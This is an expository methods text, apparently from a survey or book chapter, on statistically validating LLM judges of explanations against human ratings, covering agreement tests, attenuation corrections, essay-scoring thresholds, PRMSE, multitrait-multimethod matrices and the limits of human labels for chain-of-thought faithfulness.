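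The program that approves everything does badly here because alpha corrects for chance. The three people in that example agree perfectly, so $R_h$ is 1 and the margin is 0. Swapping in the program's grades lowers alpha to 0.48.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. When each judge used its best prompt, they passed in 95. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because trying several prompts on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. A team can avoid this by choosing the prompt using separate items.

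The result depended mostly on the task. Every judge passed the test on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion, where even the best judge's grade lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.18 when it replaced a human's. Persuasiveness is close to plausibility, so this is a reason for caution about using LLMs to judge explanations, though one dataset isn't conclusive.

About 100 items are often enough for the test. In simulations with known true labels, it accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the people when there were 100 items, and 98% when there were 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges at either size. Results were similar on a real image dataset with known labels, where the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.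 Tasks with yes-or-no labels or few grades per item need more items, and many studies of explanations have both.

Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement (alpha) is at least 0.2. The margin grows as people disagree more, and in the simulations a judge that graded at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. They also warn that a judge can pass with the whole panel while disagreeing with some of its members. On conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. If an explanation is meant for several kinds of reader, the team can run the test separately for each group that supplies at least three grades per item.

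Omar and colleagues say that the test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with people. If three people and the judge all accept a fluent justification that leaves out the professor's hint, replacing one person's grade with the judge's doesn't change the panel's agreement.

### Replacing raters of explanations

Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler version of the swap on explanations in *ACORN*, before either test existed. They collected 3,500 explanations of answers to common-sense questions, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5. Five people from a vetted pool of 28 rated each explanation on eight criteria. Replacing one of the five at random with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or Mixtral kept or raised the panel's agreement (alpha) on most criteria. This is fairly weak evidence that a judge can replace a person, because one rater in five has limited influence on alpha.

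Brassard and colleagues also compared the models' grades with the majority vote of the five people. The best correlation on each criterion ranged from 0.54, for whether the explanation contained unnecessary information, to 0.93, for whether it contrasted the possible answers. The 0.93 is largely due to differences between the sources. In three of the eight sources about 95% of the explanations were contrastive, and in the other five at most 2% were, so a judge could do well by recognising the format. The 0.54 is hard to interpret without knowing how well one person's grades would match the majority. Another criterion recorded which answer the explanation supported, and Brassard and colleagues treated a mismatch with the model's answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. The best correlation on this criterion was 0.84, but an explanation can support the model's answer and still misreport how the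 model reached it.

Brassard and colleagues also tried adding a judge to a smaller panel. The majority vote of two people and a judge correlated at 0.83 with the original five-person majority vote, compared with 0.89 for three people. The comparison favours the third person, whose vote was also counted in the five-person vote. They advised against replacing people completely and suggested using models during development and people for the final evaluation. Their models are now old, but their results still show why each criterion needs its own test.

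Khan and colleagues show this with newer judges in a study of circuit explanations, which describe how connected components of a small model carry out a task. Two people and two LLM judges graded an agent's descriptions of each component's role and of the whole task, as well as its plan for testing a hypothesis.

| What they graded | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between people and judges |
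|---|---|---|
| Description of a component's role | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Description of the task | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Soundness of the test plan | 0.46 | 0.48 |

For test plans, the judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. Replacing a person with a judge would therefore not reduce agreement much, but the grades would still be unreliable, so Khan and colleagues left this measure out of their main benchmark. For roles and tasks, the graders had a correct description to compare against, but they had no correct test plan.

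For the right-hand column, Khan and colleagues compared the lower of the two people's grades with the lower of the two judges' grades, which is not quite the comparison needed to decide whether a judge can replace a person. They also paired each judge with each person on a smaller set of 68 role descriptions. Those kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.83 between the two people, so replacing one person with one judge would probably have lowered agreement. With only two people, there were too few human grades to run the AltRA-Test.

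*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) had a larger panel but less varied material. Twelve people, mostly computer science graduate students, marked 24 explanations of software failures as pass or fail on four criteria. Three models graded the same explanations. The judges' columns below are averages over the three models.

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by judges | Agreement between judges and individual people |
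|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Gives usable next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

The judges generally passed a larger share of explanations than people did, especially on clarity and brevity. But gpt-5-mini passed a slightly smaller share than people did on identifying the problem, and the same share on next steps.

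Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable proxy for people on the first three criteria. But a judge that passed every explanation would agree with people more often than the real judges did on average, on every criterion. For identifying the problem, for example, its agreement would be 91.0%. It would do at least as well as the real judge in 11 of the 12 comparisons between a single judge and people. Kappa values calculated from the published rates range from about −0.02 to 0.16.

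These low kappas don't prove that the judges are poor, because the sample wasn't suitable for testing them. The published figures imply that none of the 24 explanations was rejected by most of the human raters on any of the first three criteria, so the study couldn't show whether the judges would catch an explanation that most people reject.

The judging conditions may also have changed between this check and the main experiment. On the 24 explanations, gpt-5-mini's pass rates for the four criteria add up to an average score of about 3.5 points. In the main experiment, it gave explanations generated from the same kind of input an average of 1.4 points out of 6. That experiment covered 12 software faults instead of 8, but even if explanations of the other four faults had all scored zero, the average would have been above 2.3.

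The repairs that followed the explanations are better evidence that the scores are informative. Porbeck and colleagues gave each explanation to a model and asked it to fix the fault. When DeepSeek-V3.2 did all the work, using mostly combinations of three kinds of debugging information, 34% of fixes succeeded after explanations in the lowest-scoring quarter and 89% after those in the highest. Some of that gap may arise because some faults are easier both to explain and to fix. Comparing high- and low-scoring explanations of the same fault would remove the effect of these differences in difficulty.

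## Convergent and discriminant validity against human ratings

Studies usually show that a judge and human raters measure the same quality by correlating their scores. Random error in either set of scores lowers the correlation, and researchers in educational testing have standard ways to deal with this. The correlation can also be too high, because people and judges may both reward something other than the quality in question. To find out what else the scores reflect, a study also needs the correlations between scores for different qualities.

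### Correcting a correlation for noise

Suppose people and a judge grade the same explanations, and their scores correlate at 0.60. Part of each score is stable and would come back if the graders repeated the work. The rest is random error, which adds spread to both sets of scores but nothing to what they have in common, so the correlation falls. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction:

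$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{HJ}}{\sqrt{r_{HH}\,r_{JJ}}}.$$

Here $r_{HJ}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{HH}$ and $r_{JJ}$ are the reliabilities of the human and judge scores. With an observed correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, the corrected correlation is 0.60/√(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.60/0.72 ≈ 0.83.

The correction for attenuation must use the reliabilities of the same scores that were correlated. If the average of three people's grades has a reliability of 0.64, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of one person's grades at about 0.37. Correlating the averages with the judge's scores but using 0.37 in the correction would give 1.09, which is impossible for a correlation.

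Correcting for both kinds of noise is also too generous when deciding whether to use the judge, because its scores will still be noisy in use. Correcting only for the raters' noise gives 0.60/√0.64, or 0.75. This estimates the correlation between the judge's actual scores and the average grade from a very large panel.

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are independent. Suppose people and the judge both rate longer explanations higher, length is unrelated to quality, and this shared preference contributes 0.20 of the 0.60 correlation. The corrected correlation is still 0.83, but the part that comes from quality is only 0.40/0.72, or 0.56. A high $r_{HH}$ does not rule this out, because a preference for length that all the raters share also raises $r_{HH}$.

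Correcting a correlation for unreliable human ratings also increases its uncertainty. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 language models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire, and had people rate how the models answered ordinary requests. Self-described verbosity correlated at 0.40 with human ratings of verbosity. The averaged human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.71. But the 95% interval around the 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and the same correction stretches it to roughly −0.3 to 1.2, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

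### Thresholds from essay scoring

Machines have scored essays in large testing programmes since the late 1990s, so testing companies had to decide early how much agreement with people was enough. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), Williamson, Xi and Breyer asked for evidence of agreement with human scores. They also asked whether the scoring system suited the purpose of the test, whether its scores related to independent measures and held up across tasks, and how their use affected different groups of people.

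The numerical thresholds for agreement became the best-known part. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate them:

- The quadratic weighted kappa or the correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- The machine–human kappa should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two people.
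- The machine and human averages should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The threshold is 0.70 because the square of that correlation is about one half, meaning that machine scores account for about half the variance in the human scores. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes a threshold of 0.80 to the 2012 paper instead of 0.70.

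The separate limit on the difference between averages is useful because it can rule out a judge that passes the first threshold. The generous judge from the earlier example, which graded every explanation one point too high, passes that threshold with a quadratic kappa of 0.71, but its average is about 0.9 standard deviations above the human average, six times the limit. The Texas Education Agency (2024) also used exact agreement, weighted kappa and the standardised difference between averages to evaluate its mix of machine and human scoring.

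Applying these essay-scoring thresholds to explanations is risky for two reasons. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machines that work alongside human scorers in high-stakes tests, whereas a judge that replaces a panel works alone. Also, a result for one kind of text is weak evidence about another. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies of language models as essay scorers. Weighted kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and some of the studies published only their best figure.

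An LLM judge's agreement with human raters can differ between criteria for the same texts. Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 score 128 English responses from a Massachusetts school test. GPT-5's weighted kappa with the official scores was 0.79 for reading and analysis but 0.50 for written expression. A single overall figure would have hidden the lower agreement on written expression.

### Measuring error against the true score

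Weighted kappa treats the human grade as the truth, so a judge loses marks for differing from a rater who made a mistake. Researchers at the testing organisation ETS proposed the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE, as an alternative. Let $M$ be the machine's score for a text, $H$ one person's grade, and $T$ the average grade the text would get from a very large number of such people. Then

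$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\text{var}(T)}.$$

A machine scores 1 if it always predicts $T$ exactly, 0 if it gives every text the average grade, and below 0 if it does worse than that.

Nobody can observe $T$, but the formula doesn't need it for each text. If some texts have grades from two people, the differences between those grades give an estimate of the raters' error variance $\sigma^2$, and

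$$E[(M-T)^2] = E[(M-H)^2] - \sigma^2.$$

One judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with human scores that have a reliability of 0.64. If both sets of scores have the same mean and a variance of 1, the mean squared difference between them is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.80. The human scores have a true variance of 0.64 and an error variance of 0.36, so the PRMSE is 1 − (0.80 − 0.36)/0.64 ≈ 0.31.

That looks poor for a judge whose scores correlate with $T$ at 0.75. PRMSE is low because the scores are too spread out for how accurate they are. If the researcher moves each score 40% of the way towards the average, PRMSE rises to 0.56, which is 0.75² and the highest this judge can reach. The same adjustment lowers weighted kappa from about 0.60 to 0.53, because kappa is highest when the two sets of scores have the same spread. Rescaling can therefore improve one statistic and worsen the other without changing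 how the judge ranks the explanations.

PRMSE has no accepted threshold. Casabianca and colleagues looked for one using an English test taken by 11,532 pupils. They altered the machine's scores for one item, a picture description graded from 0 to 2, and recalculated which of four performance levels each pupil would reach. The last column shows the results for a shortened version of the test, in which the item carried 8.7% of the points.

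| Change to the machine's scores | Weighted kappa | PRMSE | Pupils placed at the same level as with human scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 | 98.8% |
| Scores about 50% more spread out | 0.85 | 0.68 | 98.7% |
| Every score raised by more than half a standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.66 | 92.2% |
| Random noise added | 0.67 | 0.60 | 95.8% |

The noisy scores had a lower PRMSE than the raised ones but put fewer pupils at the wrong level. A bad item did limited harm here because the other items supplied more than 90% of the points. An explanation usually gets one grade per criterion. If a team accepts or rejects it on that grade, no other items reduce the effect of a grading error.

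PRMSE also can't be estimated from one human grade per text. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this and report PRMSE for every model they tested, but they describe only a single official score for each response. Their PRMSE of 0.23 for GPT-5 on written expression is consistent with the kappa of 0.50, but it is unclear how they accounted for the scorers' error.

### The highest agreement that noisy grades permit

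Even a perfect judge would not agree perfectly with noisy grades. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, worked out the limit for the common case in which two people grade each essay and the reference is their average, $Y$. Write $Y = T + e$, where $e$ is what remains of the raters' errors after averaging. A perfect scorer outputs $T$. Since $e$ is unrelated to $T$, the covariance of $T$ and $Y$ is just the variance of $T$, and the correlation is

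$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\rho_Y},$$

where $\rho_Y$ is the reliability of the average. If the scorer's grades have the same mean and spread as $Y$, weighted kappa is almost equal to the correlation, so its ceiling is also $\sqrt{\rho_Y}$. A scorer that makes as much random error as one person would reach $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_Y}$, where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of a single person's grades. Two people compared with each other reach about $\rho_1$ at best.

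Uto calculated these values for ASAP, a collection of essays by school pupils, and ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. The values are averages over essay prompts for ASAP and over six writing traits for ELLIPSE.

| Weighted kappa | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect scorer against the average of two people | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Scorer as noisy as one person, against the average | 0.805 | 0.577 |
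| One person against another | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| A strong specialised scoring model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The specialised models score clearly above the agreement between two people, although their results come from slightly different set-ups. This doesn't mean they are better at grading than people. On ELLIPSE, two people get 0.50 against each other, but a scorer exactly as noisy as one person would get 0.58 against the average, because averaging removes part of the error. A study that compares the judge with the panel's average should therefore compare each person with the average of the other people, rather than with one other person at a time. The Alternative Annotator Test includes this comparison.

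The formula for the ceiling assumes that raters' errors are independent. Uto warns that if raters share a bias, the true ceiling for an ideal scorer may be lower than the formula gives, because averaging doesn't remove a shared error. In that case, an LLM judge that had picked up the raters' bias could reach the calculated ceiling even though one that graded quality perfectly would fall short of it. Uto also leaves open how accurate the approximation is for very lopsided scores, and scores of explanations are often lopsided.

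### Single explanations and model averages

A study can correlate scores for single explanations, or it can average each model's scores first and correlate the averages. Using averages nearly always gives a higher correlation. In the verbosity study, Contreras sampled 2,500 answers from the 25 models. Three LLM judges rated all of them on five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The correlations between people and judges ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 for single answers and from 0.38 to 0.78 for the averages by model.

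The study gives an intraclass correlation for each quality at the level of single answers:

| Quality | Single answers (intraclass correlation) | Averages by model (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness: refuses or adds caution | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity: adds unrequested material | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness: adapts to the user | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness: original and opinionated | 0.16 | 0.57 |
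| Deference: stays in scope, withholds judgment | 0.12 | 0.38 |

For boldness, the correlation is much higher for model averages than for single explanations, and averaging alone can produce a similar jump. Suppose 25 models each write 12 explanations. For both the human raters and the judge, 10% of the variance in scores comes from differences between models and 90% from differences between explanations by the same model. The raters and the judge agree perfectly about which models are better, but not at all about which of a model's explanations are better. The correlation for single explanations is then 0.10. Averaging 12 explanations cuts the unshared variance from 0.90 to 0.075, which raises the correlation to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.075), or 0.57. This judge would be somewhat useful for ranking models, but it couldn't help anyone choose between two explanations from the same model.

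Pooling single explanations from very different sources can mislead in a similar way, as with ACORN's correlation of 0.93 for whether explanations contrasted the possible answers. If a judge is used to find individual bad explanations, a study can calculate the correlation separately within each model or source. If it is used to rank models, correlating the model averages is appropriate, but the sample size is then the number of models. For verbosity, Contreras reports a correlation of 0.53 between the human averages and the judge averages over all 2,500 answers, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.82.

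The choice of explanations matters too. Contreras picked the 300 answers for human rating so that low, middling and high judge scores were all well represented. This helps to cover rare cases, but it widens the spread of scores, and a wider spread raises the correlation. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, and the judge's scores have $u$ times the standard deviation in the sample that they have in ordinary use, a correlation of $r$ becomes

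$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1+(u^2-1)\,r^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.40$, doubling the spread gives 0.66 and halving it gives 0.21, though the judge is the same in all three cases.

Contreras points out this inflation. For guardedness, the correlation between people's and judges' average scores for each model was 0.78 when the judges' averages covered only the 300 chosen answers, and 0.63 when they covered all 2,500. Some of that difference must have another cause, because people and judges rated the same answers only in the smaller set. The same caution applies to a set with equal numbers of sound and defective explanations. A study should report the spread of scores both in its sample and in ordinary use, so that readers can correct for the inflation.

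### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a measure should correlate strongly with other measures of the same trait and weakly with measures of different traits. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and printing every correlation in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. In the invented example below, the traits are coherence, completeness and faithfulness, and the methods are human rating and an LLM judge. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between the two methods on the same trait are in bold.

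| | Human coherence | Human completeness | Human faithfulness | Judge coherence | Judge completeness | Judge faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coherence | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Human completeness | 0.45 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Human faithfulness | 0.40 | 0.38 | (0.64) | | | |
| Judge coherence | **0.62** | 0.43 | 0.41 | (0.90) | | |
| Judge completeness | 0.44 | **0.55** | 0.33 | 0.70 | (0.85) | |
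| Judge faithfulness | 0.48 | 0.40 | **0.35** | 0.78 | 0.72 | (0.81) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. Each bold figure should be clearly above zero and large enough to take seriously.
2. It should be higher than the correlations between either of its two scores and the other method's scores for different traits.
3. It should be higher than the correlations between that trait and the others within a single method.
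4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method measured them.

Only the first criterion concerns convergent validity, and most judge–human comparisons address only that one. For the other criteria, the table below shows the highest competing correlation.

| | Coherence (0.62) | Completeness (0.55) | Faithfulness (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Pass | Pass | Weak pass |
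| Criterion 2 | Pass: 0.48 | Pass: 0.44 | Fail: 0.48 |
| Criterion 3 | Fail: 0.78 | Fail: 0.72 | Fail: 0.78 |

Criterion 3 is strict, and real matrices often fail it because grades from the same source reflect that source's grading habits. The failure on criterion 2 is more serious. The judge's faithfulness score correlates more strongly with human coherence ratings (0.48) than with human faithfulness ratings (0.35). Human faithfulness ratings also correlate more strongly with the judge's coherence score (0.41) than with its faithfulness score.

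The matrix also fails criterion 4. In the human ratings, coherence and completeness are the most highly correlated pair, and completeness and faithfulness are the least. In the judge's ratings, coherence and faithfulness are the most highly correlated pair, and coherence and completeness are the least.

The matrix suggests that almost all of the 0.35 correlation between the judge's and the human raters' faithfulness scores could come through coherence, which would be a worse problem than measuring faithfulness imprecisely. If the judge's faithfulness score were just a noisy copy of its coherence score, it would still correlate with human faithfulness at about 0.78 × 0.41, or 0.32. Adjusting for the judge's coherence score reduces the correlation between the two faithfulness scores to 0.05.

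Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the failure. Spearman's correction raises the correlation between the two faithfulness scores to 0.49, but it also raises the correlation between human faithfulness and judge coherence to 0.54. Sampling error could explain it, because with 100 explanations the gap between 0.35 and 0.41 could easily arise by chance. It would take about 400 explanations for a gap of that size to be significant at the 5% level. The gap between 0.35 and 0.78 is too large to be due to chance at either sample size.

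### Halo effects

A halo effect is a common cause of high correlations within a method. ETS (2013) describes it in human essay scoring as a rater generalising an impression of one characteristic to the whole essay. An LLM judge that gives an explanation higher scores for completeness and faithfulness because it is well written would produce the 0.78 correlation in the matrix.

Qualities can correlate highly without a halo effect, since more coherent explanations may really be more complete. After correction for noise, coherence and faithfulness correlate at 0.56 in the human ratings and 0.91 in the judge's. People can have halo effects too, so 0.56 may itself be too high, but it is hard to see why the true correlation would be as high as 0.91.

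The prompt format could cause some of this correlation. A judge that grades several criteria in one response has already written its coherence grade before it grades faithfulness, and may keep the two consistent. A researcher can test this by grading each criterion in a separate call. If the correlation stays near 0.78, the likelier explanation is that the judge treats the two criteria as the same thing, and the researcher needs to check how the prompt defines them. Human raters can also grade one criterion at a time so that one grade doesn't influence another.

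Surface features such as length also belong in the matrix, since a program can count them without error. In Contreras's study, the judges' average verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words per answer, and the human averages at 0.44. Contreras takes this to mean that the judges' ratings almost reduce to length, while people give length only moderate weight. The claim about the judges is sound, and it matters because the raters were supposed to grade unrequested material, not length. The contrast with people is doubtful because the human averages had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for this by dividing 0.44 by √0.31 raises the human correlation to 0.79, so most of the apparent difference could be noise in the human ratings.

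The matrix also depends on the methods being different enough not to share the same biases. Two LLM judges are a poor choice, as is a judge paired with a model's self-description. For responsiveness, the models' questionnaire answers correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the models' behaviour. A study that used only language models would have counted the 0.53 as convergent evidence. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04) but would not be significant after correction for testing five qualities, so Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

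### Mismatched criteria in a study of interviews

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations that show what a failure of discriminant validity can look like in real data. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, graded them all with ready-made metrics from an Amazon service. People graded 60 of the interpretations, 12 from each model, for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The rank correlations below compare the five models' average scores.

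| Judge's metric | Human accuracy | Human nuance | Human coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correctness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Amazon's "faithfulness" means that a response stays within the text it was given, so the nearest human criterion is accuracy. The judge's faithfulness metric correlated most weakly with human ratings of accuracy and most strongly with human ratings of coherence. Coherence is the only quality that both the judge and the human raters scored under the same name. The correlation between those two sets of scores, 0.36, is the lowest in its row and column, whereas Campbell and Fiske's second criterion requires it to be the highest.

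The judge also seems to have distinguished between the qualities less well than people did. Its published average scores for faithfulness and correctness rank the five models in the same order. The human rankings for accuracy and coherence were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05).

With only five models, all of these figures are fragile. A rank correlation of 0.90 means the two orders differ only by one swap between neighbours. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, and it came last on human coherence and on all three of the judge's metrics in the table. An obvious defect in one model therefore accounts for part of the agreement. Han and colleagues recommend using judges to eliminate weak models because people and the judge put the same two models at the bottom, but two random orders of five models would share the same bottom two one time in ten.

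The individual grades show more about what the judge was measuring. Its coherence metric gave 59 of the 60 interpretations the top mark, so it barely distinguished between them. On faithfulness, the judge often rated literal wording above a sensible reading. A model described a speaker who said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" as astonished. People gave that interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5 across their three criteria, but the judge gave it 2 because it added something the speaker had not stated. A model interpreted another excerpt, which began "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", as the speaker describing extensive experience as an educator. People gave that interpretation 2.22, and the judge gave it 5.

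Han and colleagues could not have built a proper matrix from these data, because the human raters and the judge answered different questions. A study in which both grade the same criteria, as in ACORN, can report the full matrix without further grading.

The sample must include explanations that are strong on one quality and weak on another, such as fluent ones that omit a main cause and clumsy ones that include it. If every coherent explanation in the sample is also complete, even an excellent judge will give nearly the same scores for coherence and completeness. Researchers can look for explanations with this kind of mismatch among ordinary ones or create them by editing an explanation to change one quality but not the others.

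## Why agreement with humans does not establish faithfulness

If human raters can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one, a judge that agrees with them perfectly can't either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that raters normally can't tell the difference, because people who understood how the model reached its answer wouldn't need an explanation, and people who don't understand it have nothing to compare the explanation with. Raters' grades therefore measure how convincing they find the text. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg add, researchers can't collect correct labels from people, which would also rule out training a judge on such labels.

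The argument is too broad, because someone can know one fact about what caused an answer, such as which hint an experimenter planted, without understanding the model. It is much stronger when applied to raters who see only the question, the answer and the explanation.

### The shared error in numbers

Let $P$ be an explanation's plausibility and $F$ its faithfulness, each with a variance of 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Suppose the human raters and the judge both respond only to plausibility, with some random error:

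$$H = P + e_H, \qquad J = P + e_J.$$

The errors are independent of each other and of $P$ and $F$, and each has a variance of 0.25. Both sets of scores then have a variance of 1.25, and their covariance is 1, so

$$\text{corr}(H,J) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 1.25}} = 0.80.$$

Each set has a reliability of 1/1.25, which is also 0.80, so the correction for attenuation raises the correlation to 0.80/0.80, or 1.00. The judge's correlation with faithfulness is

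$$\text{corr}(J,F) = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1.25}} = 0.89\rho.$$

If plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), the judge's correlation with faithfulness is 0. If they correlate at $\rho = 0.3$, it is 0.27. The judge's correlation with the human raters is 0.80 in both cases because it doesn't depend on $\rho$.

Averaging five raters raises the judge's correlation with the panel to 0.87 without improving the judge, whose correlation with faithfulness stays at 0.27. If the scores are normally distributed, the judge and a single rater would prefer the same explanation in a random pair about 80% of the time, but the judge would prefer the more faithful one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

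The corrected correlation of 1.00 is accurate, since the human raters and the judge measure the same quality, plausibility. Labelling both scales "faithfulness" would not change any of the numbers.

### What readers can tell about the process

The calculation assumes that readers pick up nothing about faithfulness from the text beyond what makes it plausible. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested people on a related ability, recognising which sentences in a model's reasoning affected what it wrote next. To identify those sentences, they removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence with its randomness turned off. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, they counted the removed one as an influence.

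Eighty readers then answered 50 multiple-choice questions built from these results. Each question marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the later sentence, and showed what the model wrote when the influential one was removed. Readers identified that sentence 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of the readers chose the same option, it was right only about 40% of the time.

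One question concerned a boy who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters". When the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." was removed, the model instead began to write about what it should find first. Removing an earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, made no difference, although that sentence looks like the obvious source. This was presumably because the original problem was still in the model's input.

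The example also shows a limit of the test, which counts a remark that only sets the pace of the reasoning as an influence. Readers asked which sentences supported the final answer might do better. The problems were easy arithmetic that the models always solved. The result is still a concern for anyone who relies on human labels, because readers did little better than chance even with the altered sentence as extra help.

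Measuring how much an explanation helps people, instead of asking their opinion of it, doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighted text did not affect any of its answers.

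### Expert labels based on visible signs

*FaithCoT-Bench* is the most thorough attempt here to have people label faithfulness directly. Two experts in language-model reasoning read more than 1,000 reasoning traces from four models, along with the questions and final answers. They looked for signs that the model had built its argument around an answer it already had, or that the argument broke down partway through. These signs included skipped steps, one-sided attention to the chosen option, and unexplained reversals. For one trace, about which ethnic group loves dancing, the recorded reason was "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which is a guess about the model's process based on how it wrote.

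The experts first worked alone. They then discussed cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject.

Agreement reached through discussion is different from independent agreement. Suppose two people label 100 traces, each calls about half of them unfaithful, and they agree on 75. Their kappa is about 0.50. They then discuss the other 25, settle 17 and discard 8. They now agree on all 92 remaining traces, so kappa is 1.00, although neither has become better at recognising an unfaithful trace. Discussion can improve labels, since one person may notice a contradiction that the other missed. But the final kappa doesn't show how often two people working alone would reach the same verdict, and discarding the hardest traces makes the set easier for any judge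 tested on it.

*FaithCoT-Bench* then compared these labels with the verdicts of several kinds of detector. Some altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed, some tracked the model's word probabilities, and two were LLM judges. An LLM judge had the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall, in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On the logic and mathematics questions, the judge that assessed the whole trace agreed with the labels with a kappa between 0.30 and 0.67.

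The paper takes this as evidence that judges with a rubric can detect subtle unfaithfulness. But its annotator instructions and its judge prompt define faithfulness in nearly the same terms and describe the same two kinds of failure. Labels that come from reading the text favour a detector that reads the text. The earlier formulas show how large this advantage could be. Add a test that alters the reasoning, and let its scores equal faithfulness plus random error with a variance of 0.25. With $\rho = 0.3$, the correlations are:

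| | With the human labels | With faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the text | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Test that alters the reasoning | 0.24 | 0.89 |

The judge would easily score higher in the comparison, although the other test is a far better measure of faithfulness. Real tests of this kind are less accurate than the one in the example. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model may ignore altered text and answer from what it learned in training, and that unnatural text can cause odd behaviour such as a refusal. The tests' low agreement with the experts could therefore come from faults in the tests, faults in the labels, or both, and the benchmark can't show which.

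*FaithCoT-Bench* argues that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible signs, which can substitute for a process that nobody can see. It cites Jacovi and Goldberg in support, although they reject human judgement of faithfulness. The argument is still reasonable for some signs. If a chain of thought argues for one option and then picks another without giving a reason, it can't be a complete account of how the model chose.

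Agreement does not show that raters can detect unfaithful traces without such signs. Suppose 30 of 100 traces are unfaithful and 12 of those contain a visible sign. If the experts and the judge both flag exactly those 12, their kappa is 1.00, but they both miss the other 18, which make up about a fifth of the 88 traces they call faithful.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. The experts labeled fewer traces unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash than for two small open models, and the paper suggests that larger or better-trained models may reason more transparently. But those models may just write more tidily, and labels based on the text would look the same in either case.

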